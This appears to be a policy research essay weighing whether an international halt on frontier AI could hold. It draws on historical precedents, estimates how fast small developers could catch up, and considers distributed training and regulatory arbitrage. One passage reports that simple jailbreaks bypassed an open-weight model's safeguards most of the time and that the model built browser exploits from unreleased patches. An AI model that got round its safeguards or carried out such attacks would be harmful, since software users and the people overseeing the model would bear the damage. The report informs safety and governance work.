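As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, in remarks collected in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). By the end of 1964, five had tested a bomb. In March 1963, as president, he told reporters he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and perhaps 15, 20 or 25 later in the 1970s, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. There are now nine, according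 to SIPRI's yearbook summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his 1963 warning described what might happen if the talks failed. The gap between the 25 nuclear powers he warned of and today's nine therefore doesn't measure what treaties achieved. It is more useful to count the countries that considered building a bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) found that 31 had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver (today's nine plus South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs). Two-thirds of the countries that explored a programme never got the bomb, but 59 percent of those that launched one did. Governments seem to be much easier to dissuade before they have committed themselves.

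Five of the ten had their weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty lets those five keep them. Every other member promises not to build any and accepts inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it may now have about 60 warheads, with enough material for at least 30 more.

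North Korea is the best precedent for a small, determined actor acquiring a restricted technology despite opposition. Inspectors caught it violating nuclear rules 14 years before its first nuclear test. Other governments offered aid, imposed sanctions and considered an attack, but enforcement failed because none was willing to risk a war.

Most countries had less reason to try to build nuclear weapons. An ally's weapons partly substitute for a country's own, and American protection helped keep West Germany and Japan from building any. Such protection discourages countries from building their own only while the ally seems reliable. SIPRI reports that several European governments, including Germany's, want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also ended three review conferences in a row without an agreed document.

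The great powers restrained themselves far less. The United States and Russia own about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads. Nuclear weapons are therefore a poor example for arguing that a small developer will build advanced AI regardless, but a good one for doubting that the United States and China will hold back.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, soon after deciding to rebuild its old biological weapons programme around genetic engineering (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Because the programme was illegal, it was more secret than the nuclear one.

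The Soviet program was also enormous. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military institutes and 47 other facilities, many of them disguised as civilian drug research. Kenneth Alibek, a senior official who defected, put the staff at about 70,000. They studied about 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen. By 1987 they could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week. But they never completed a system for delivering germs by intercontinental missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

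Western governments had clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, though Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In 1984 the United States formally accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. The full scale of the program became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects a whistleblower to expose a covert AI project. Its civilian part, Biopreparat, had about 9,000 scientists and engineers. If it averaged half that number between 1972 and 1989, they worked a total of about 76,000 person-years before one of them revealed much to the West. A secret AI project with 500 researchers would take about 150 years to reach that total. But the Soviet Union had closed borders and a feared secret police, and researchers in most countries today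 could talk much more easily.

The motive is puzzling, because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and little need for plague weapons, as some Soviet officers said at the time. Zilinskas thinks that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, promoted military uses partly to win support for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science had fallen behind. The general in charge of the programme probably argued that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but in the late 1960s the United States had also run a deception campaign to suggest it had a secret one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake."

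Without inspections, the treaty let the Soviet Union cheat and gave Soviet officials no way to learn that the United States wasn't cheating. Soviet officials might not have accepted inspections, though.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in April 1992 and ordered its end, but it is unclear whether it ended. The US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia had absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it and still maintains an offensive one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) were less sure, because outsiders have never been inside the three military institutes that matter most.

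### Cloned and edited humans

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was cloned from an adult cell, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had, but offered no evidence. Many countries ban human cloning, though the United States has no federal ban and there is no binding global treaty. The law may not be the main deterrent, because Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts and few parents would accept those odds for a child.

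Edited embryos are a better test, because someone did break the rules. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui said he had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to produce twin girls immune to HIV. The authorities began investigating immediately, according to *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019). They found that his team had falsified regulatory paperwork, Scientific American reported, and He and two colleagues pleaded guilty. Yicai Global's *He Jiankui Gets 3 years for Illegal Human Embryo Gene-Editing* (2019) reported that a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The same article said the court counted three edited babies. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reported that he was also banned from reproductive medicine for life.

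A small team therefore did what the rules forbade, and the public found out when its leader sought credit. Someone content to stay anonymous might have escaped notice for years. But He Jiankui's success didn't set off a rush. Eight years later, the companies that hope to follow him are still doing research.

Two American embryo-editing start-ups closed within the past year, and neither had announced a breakthrough, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026). One couldn't raise more money, and the other broke up after its founders quarrelled. But Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and Cathy Tie, a founder of the start-up that broke up, started another in March. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Tie's new company's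 laboratory in New York, where it is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes. Both Preventive and Tie's company want to show that embryo editing is safe enough to permit. If they succeed, the taboo will have delayed the technology, and perhaps made it safer, without preventing it.

### American nuclear power

None of the American nuclear reactors running today began construction between 1979 and 2012. Nobody banned them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold, so utilities mostly stopped trying. (Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so regulation wasn't the only cause.)

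Until about 1970, nuclear power got cheaper as many technologies do, with costs falling by a fixed percentage each time total capacity doubled. A 20 percent drop per doubling, for example, would cut costs roughly in half after three doublings. Around 1970, costs began to rise instead. Companies that built fewer plants learned less about building them cheaply, which gave them less reason to build more.

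Regulators also had incentives to favor restraint. Korzekwa notes that they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and face no penalty for refusing something useful. The restraint lasted even though switching from coal to nuclear power could have saved the United States tens of billions of dollars a year and many lives.

No company built an illegal reactor. One would have been impossible to hide, and Korzekwa points out that even proposing to ignore the safety rules could ruin an executive's reputation. American rules restrained nuclear power in the United States, but other countries kept building, as the "someone else" argument predicts. Costs rose much more slowly in France, and China built dozens of reactors. Americans still got the safety they wanted from reactors at home, because most of a reactor's danger is local.

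### Encryption and the ozone layer

Strong encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. For decades the United States treated it as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which readers abroad could scan back into a computer.

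The government also tried to influence which encryption Americans used within the country. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave officials a way to listen. Hardly anyone wanted one, and the next year a researcher at AT&T found a way around the official access. The government soon dropped the plan.

Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, but the main export limits lasted until 2000. Until then, American companies often gave foreign customers weaker software with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. So the controls weakened ordinary people's security for years, but they didn't stop anyone who made an effort to get the strong version.

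The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a much easier task. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It gave poorer countries more time and money to switch, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. Members had to end nearly all production of CFC-11 by 2010.

In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Investigators from a campaign group found Chinese foam makers who openly discussed using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces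 of Shandong and Hebei. China raided factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

The cheating went on for around six years, but the extra emissions were less than 5 percent of the world's annual emissions in the late 1980s, and the treaty still prevented nearly all the emissions it was meant to prevent. By contrast, the first copy of encryption software to leave the country did most of the damage to the policy, because anyone could copy it again for free.

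### How AI compares

Five features explain much of the difference between these cases. AI resembles the successes in some respects and the failures in others.

| Feature | Cases where it helped restraint | Cases where it hurt restraint | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed of the advantage | Cloning and embryo editing: slow. CFC-11: slightly cheaper foam. Nuclear power: large, but spread across society. Biological weapons: small for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons and encryption: large and immediate | Large. Disputed: how quickly organisations can turn better models into wealth or power |
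| Substitutes | Nuclear power: coal and gas. CFC-11: other chemicals. Embryo editing: screening embryos. Biological weapons: nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons: only an ally's. Encryption: none as good | Disputed: narrow systems and existing models may cover many needs, but perhaps not military ones |
| Visibility | Reactors, nuclear tests and, after a delay, CFC-11 in the air | Biological weapons, embryo editing and encryption software | Large training sites are visible; small runs and copied weights are not. Disputed: how long dangerous training will need large sites |
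| Number of suppliers | Nuclear weapons and power: few sources of enriched uranium and reactors | Biology laboratories, fertility clinics and programmers: many. CFC-11: small illegal plants | Few for advanced chips, many for old chips and open weights. Disputed: how long advanced chips will be necessary |
| Is one violation enough? | CFC-11, nuclear power, cloning and embryo editing: no | Encryption: one copy defeats the rule. A contagious weapon: possibly. One nuclear bomb: enough to destroy a city | Disputed: harm may grow with the number of systems, or one system may endanger everyone |

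The last row may matter most. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one if the concern is waste, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. Suppose 31 countries each considered a dangerous AI project and a treaty stopped 21 of them, which is roughly the nuclear record. If each project would do the same limited damage, the treaty would prevent two-thirds of the total damage. If any one project could kill everybody, stopping 21 would achieve little unless it also delayed the other ten.

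Published AI models resemble encryption software in that nobody can recall them. Training a new frontier model more closely resembles enriching uranium, because it requires scarce equipment from a few suppliers and a large building to house it. Inspection is harder than with uranium, though, since a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A government following the nuclear precedent would therefore have to act before the model's weights got out, because the precedent would help much less afterwards.

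AI developers may also depend less than nuclear developers on learning from commercial use. Nuclear technology stagnated when utilities stopped building reactors, but an AI company might keep improving a model in its own laboratory without selling it. Limits on sales could therefore fail to affect the most dangerous research. Korzekwa is very uncertain about this.

### Forgotten technologies and useful delays

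A list of precedents drawn from memory will probably contain too many cases where restraint failed, because people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. The nuclear arms race is well known, but few people know that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that the United States spent fifteen years trying to develop nuclear-powered aircraft. Some abandoned ideas were simply bad, though, and those cases are not evidence that people can give up a technology worth having.

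Researchers who look for examples of restraint can overestimate how common it is. Korzekwa's project chose cases in which people had hesitated over something valuable, so it can't show how often people hesitate. Secret violations also make restraint look more successful than it is. Someone compiling a list in 1975 could easily have counted the new biological weapons treaty as a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

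For these reasons, nobody can estimate the chance of restraining AI by counting past cases. People also disagree about what counts as success. North Korea tested a bomb 21 years after joining the treaty, which was a failure for a treaty meant to keep it unarmed for good. But 21 years would be far more than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research, and possibly too few for Scher and colleagues, who think the work could take decades. PGP reached foreign users so quickly that the export rules barely delayed anyone looking for it, which would be a failure by any of these standards.

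### The determinists' reply

Barnett and colleagues discount nuclear power and cloning, two of the most encouraging cases, because nuclear power had substitutes and cloning might take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage. They are right about cloning. A dictator who cloned the country's best scientists would wait twenty-five years for the results, and the clones might choose other careers. They are mostly right about nuclear power too. Its benefits were large, but a utility that built an expensive reactor couldn't collect payment for the cleaner air.

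Korzekwa offers two cases with faster benefits. In 2020, researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers with Covid, which might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. No one ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research. These cases show that professional norms can outweigh a large benefit to society. But Korzekwa says it is unclear who could have captured the benefit, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI differs in this respect because a company that sells it collects much of the benefit itself.

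The taboo against reflecting sunlight was also fragile. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has a huge research community and many investors, so a taboo would be much harder to establish.

The determinists' theory is worse at predicting who will cheat. The Soviet Union ran a vast illegal programme for weapons it hardly needed, and Chinese factories broke the ozone treaty to make foam slightly more cheaply. Both could do so because nobody was checking closely. Yet most of the countries that explored nuclear weapons, the most decisive military technology of the century, ended up without them. Cheating depends on the size of the advantage, but also on the chances of getting caught and the consequences.

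The older examples have a similar weakness. Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, and nineteenth-century Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from competitors because smugglers took the designs abroad. In both cases, people were copying something that already worked. These are good precedents for the spread of stolen or published AI models, but weaker ones for a small group that has to train a new frontier model with no one to copy.

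The size of AI's advantage also depends on what the rule forbids. Barnett and colleagues compare a country that adopts AI with one that refuses it, and the country that refuses would indeed fall far behind. But under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, every country could keep using existing models, so a country that cheated would gain only what a better model added. A slightly better coding assistant might not be worth the sanctions. A superintelligence could be worth almost any risk if its builder expected to control it, but a government that expected to lose control of it would have no reason to build it.

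## Whether a small developer can reach the frontier

The claim that a small developer can reach the frontier can mean three things: that it can run a model somebody else trained, that it can match a model that led the field a year or more ago, or that it can lead the field.

### Running somebody else's model

Small groups can already run very capable models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI introduced in July, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would just fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At the price Scher and colleagues assume, about $31,000 a chip, these would cost roughly $560,000, which a university department or a criminal gang could afford.

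Such a model can do real damage. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and with no human input, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. It failed against Chrome. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Zhipu AI, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

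This feat therefore depends mainly on how good the published models are. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) had reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

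Most other measurements find a longer lag. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

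The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

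All of these figures also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic has three, from August, September and November, and the November one is well ahead of its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The best open-weight model is therefore more than 93 days behind the best model in existence, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

Projecting the lag forward would also be a mistake. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured the same kind of gap and predicted the date it would close, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

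None of this shows that a small developer can train such a model. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's backers, Zhipu has sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability, since somebody has to keep paying for them. If these companies stopped publishing their models, or their governments barred them from doing so, small groups would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no better ones from these companies.

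### Chips and money

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, by Epoch AI's count, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The amount added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a developer that buys one batch of chips and stops will soon have a much smaller share of the world's total.

China's position shows how hard it is to escape the main suppliers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite photographs of the site's cooling units to work out how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Only two of the other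 Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

Horinger has also required $6.4 billion in capital so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and its first building opened 20 months after workers began clearing the land. Huawei designs its own chips and has a huge home market, yet *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts its total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of each chip to limit it more than the memory shortage by about 2028. A small country would do far worse if it tried to make its own chips.

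A single training run needs less computing power than the size of these sites suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this month that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outsiders had usually guessed too high. The draft treaty's figures are based on an H100 doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million if renting a chip costs $2 an hour. The run would take just under four months on ten thousand chips, two weeks at Horinger, and about a day at Colossus 2.

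Many companies and nearly all governments could afford $56 million, but that is the price for a developer that already knows exactly what to do and gets it right the first time. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training of the models it released. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

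His disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute thresholds. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because it suggests that unmonitored clusters will be dangerous sooner than people had planned for. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Both can be right, because even if one or two models went over 10²⁶, models close to the frontier did not. California's main AI law counts a model as a frontier model only above that figure.

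### How long catching up takes

Suppose the leading companies halt, and the best model they leave behind took *C* operations to train. A small developer can afford only *S* operations. If better methods divide the compute required by *g* every year, the small developer can match the halted frontier once *C*/*g*ᵗ has fallen to *S*. Solving for the number of years gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*S*) / ln *g*.

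| Compute gap, *C*/*S* | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A hundredfold gap is realistic, as it is the difference between 10²⁶ operations and 10²⁴, above which the draft treaty bans training. If the developer also adds chips, the waiting time falls further. Doubling its compute every year at the 3× rate has the same effect as the 6× rate with a fixed budget.

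The estimates of *g* differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper that compares how well language models built between 2012 and 2023 predict text, so it covers only pretraining, not the later stages that teach a model to reason or write code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and tests of many kinds on one scale and estimates about 6×. Benchmarks reflect all of a model's training, so a higher figure makes sense.

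The 60× figure, from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measures how much less compute later models need to match a capability after it first appears. This is the right measure for a small developer, but one critic objected that a few models drive the result, especially Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their makers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next company could easily match those models with much less.

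Savings of that kind probably can't continue at the same rate, because a follower can remove a leader's waste only once. Suppose the first year brings a 60× saving and each later year brings 3×. A 100× gap then takes about a year and a half to close, not much longer than in the table, but a 1,000× gap takes 3.6 years instead of 1.7. The 60× rate is most plausible when the gap is small and the leader was wasteful.

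The falling price of using AI does not show that a small developer can afford to reach the frontier. Prices fall when chips improve, when companies compete, and when developers train small models on the outputs of large ones. A small model trained this way may be very cheap to run, but it exists only because somebody paid to train the large one.

The gap between American and Chinese companies offers a rough check on this calculation. By Parrack's figures, a leading American company may have 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. The formula then gives a lag of about 14 months if *g* is 3×, eight months if it is 6× and just under four months if it is 60×. The measured lags are mostly between three and seven months, which seems to favour the faster estimates. But Chinese companies also buy more chips every year and learn from American models, and either would shorten the lag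 without any change in *g*. If their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, the lag at 6× would be under six months.

### Why better methods don't put small developers in front

The table assumes that the leaders have stopped. If they haven't, they can use the better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an *access effect*, which lets more developers afford to train a model of a given ability, from a *performance effect*, which lets every developer train a better model with the compute it already has. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even while old ones spread.

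Suppose a small developer always has a hundredth of the leader's compute and both use the same methods, which improve 6× a year. The small developer will match today's frontier in 2.6 years, but the leader will have advanced just as far by then, so the gap will never close. To lead, the small developer would need a method that the large companies lack and can't quickly copy, or the leader would have to stop advancing.

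The sum may also overestimate how much a new method helps at small scale. Researchers once estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations on small models and added estimates for others from published work. Together these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their work, adds that developers gained a lot in 2022 by correcting a mistaken rule about how to scale up transformers.

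Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed for a frontier-sized model tenfold but only halves it for a model trained on a hundredth as much. The table would show a hundredfold gap shrinking to tenfold, when for the small developer it has shrunk only to fiftyfold. The study ends in 2023, though, and nobody knows whether newer techniques, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, depend on scale in the same way.

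Progress at the frontier has also sped up. METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's internal code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

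If new methods caused the jump, *g* may have risen for anybody who knows them. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem around March. It could then apply two years of accumulated research all at once, with far more chips than before. If so, much of the jump is one large company catching up, and a small developer gets little from it. The OpenAI data don't include how much compute each model took, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

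### If the leaders stopped publishing

The catch-up calculation relies on historical values of *g*, which is a weakness, especially under a halt. Those values come from years when thousands of well-paid researchers were looking for better methods, testing them on huge clusters and releasing the results as papers or products. If the leading companies halted, much of that work would stop. If *g* fell from 6 to 2, a hundredfold gap would take 6.6 years to close instead of 2.6. At 1.5, it would take more than 11 years.

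Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, and they seem to think this slows others down. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

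Last summer provided some evidence of how much followers depend on leaders. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese companies released no model that made much of an impression. Many people concluded that their progress had come from copying. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls it the plainest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot says that its earlier leap with K3 came from new designs, including a different training method and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate distant parts of a text.

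By Raschka's measure, the gap even shrank, from 95 days when K3 came out to 64 days when K3.1 Pro did. Two months is a short test, however, and Moonshot could have trained the new model partly on material it collected before the defences were in place. Moonshot also has an obvious reason to play down copying. The episode suggests that a well-funded company with its own researchers can keep making progress for a while without a leader's outputs. It is weak evidence about what a group of fifty people who have never trained a large model could do.

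A leader also shows its followers what is possible. When OpenAI released a reasoning model in 2024, other companies learned that the approach worked before they knew the details. After a halt, nobody would provide that kind of hint. A small developer that wanted to go *beyond* the halted frontier would have to choose among many unproven ideas and test the promising ones at a scale it could barely afford.

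A halt can't take back what the leaders have already published, though. A small developer could start from an open-weight model and train it further, which is why the draft treaty sets a lower limit on such training. Every open-weight release before a halt begins makes catching up easier, so withholding weights for a few months before an agreement might hinder small developers more than a slightly lower threshold afterwards.

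### Training across many sites

A small developer with no single site large enough might be able to combine several. In ordinary training, however, all the chips compare results after every small step, which requires links far faster than the internet. Newer methods let each site train by itself for many steps and combine its results with the others' only occasionally. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, matched ordinary training in small experiments with about 500 times less communication.

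Volunteers and start-ups have since trained real models in this way. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its contributors used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion words and word fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each word or fragment, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 1,700 times as large.

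At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models, but were still roughly a thousand times smaller. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. But 20-fold growth would be hard to sustain, because it takes only a few hundred more chips when starting from a tiny base and hundreds of thousands at a larger scale. The largest network Epoch AI found had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a frontier data centre.

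Splitting training across many sites doesn't create more chips, and volunteers would have to supply them from the minority that large companies and governments don't already own. It also makes training less efficient, because copies of the model diverge when sites rarely communicate, and the slowest connection can hold up the rest. These problems matter less to a rich company that joins a few of its own large data centres with dedicated cables. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish that case from networks in which many independent people contribute machines, and complain that policy discussions often confuse the two.

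The difference matters for the "someone else" argument because a company with several large sites is not a small developer, while a network of volunteers is small but, for now, years from the frontier. These methods mainly weaken the assumption that a large training run needs a large building, so they make illegal training harder to detect before they make it easier to afford.

### When AI can do the research

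Small developers have so far lacked chips, experience and expert staff. AI that could do AI research would supply the staff. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the abilities this research requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their research that AI performs, so outsiders can follow the change.

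People disagree about how much this has contributed so far. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and many observers credit AI coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress doubled in the same way a year earlier, before the agents were any good. Both jumps could have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. In Epoch AI's office test, no model reliably met the group's standards, and models struggled most with tasks that called for judgement, such as designing an informative experiment.

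If models become good enough to do AI research, they would probably widen the gap between large and small developers for as long as the leaders keep working, even though anyone with the weights could run artificial researchers. Each artificial researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. If a developer uses half its chips to run researchers, at 20 chips each, 10,000 chips give it 250 of them. Colossus 2 could run about 28,000. The large company would also have the better model, since it can use its newest one privately while everyone else waits for a published version. A small team with a few brilliant members can sometimes beat a large one when skilled people are the scarce resource, as DeepSeek's early successes suggest. That becomes less likely once a company can add researchers by adding chips.

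A halt would reverse this, because the leaders' 28,000 artificial researchers would be idle or working on something else while the small developer's 250 carried on. Those 250 might keep *g* from falling. If they made two years' worth of progress each year, starting from a rate of 6× a year, they would close a hundredfold gap in 1.3 years. With only human researchers and *g* down to 2, closing it would take 6.6 years. Experiments take time and chips however clever the researcher is, so the 1.3-year estimate may be too short, but no one has good evidence of by how much.

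Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective against AI systems that can do AI research. An inspector can interview a scientist about her work, and a secret project may have trouble recruiting her, but neither obstacle applies to a model, which is a file. If the leading companies halted development, a small developer trying to overtake them would gain more from a published model that can do AI research than from another ten thousand chips, and the leading companies decide whether to publish one.

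## Whether developers would move to permissive places

A small country that can't produce a frontier developer might still attract one from abroad by offering looser rules. The company would bring its own researchers, methods and money. A regulated region where development is slower could then lose its AI industry and still be exposed to the systems that industry builds elsewhere.

*Regulatory arbitrage* means moving an activity to a place with looser rules while still serving customers in a stricter one. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models it as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other's moves.

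### The game between governments and companies

The government moves first. It usually regulates only what happens inside its borders, where it has police, courts and inspectors. A company can then comply, leave the market, or evade the rules by moving the activity abroad and continuing to sell to the same customers. If companies evade, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to what they do abroad. After some rounds of this, the game ends in one of four ways:

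1. The government doesn't regulate, because it sees little harm or thinks evasion would cost too much to police.
2. Companies comply.
3. Some companies comply, others evade, and the government puts up with it.
4. Companies withdraw from the market.

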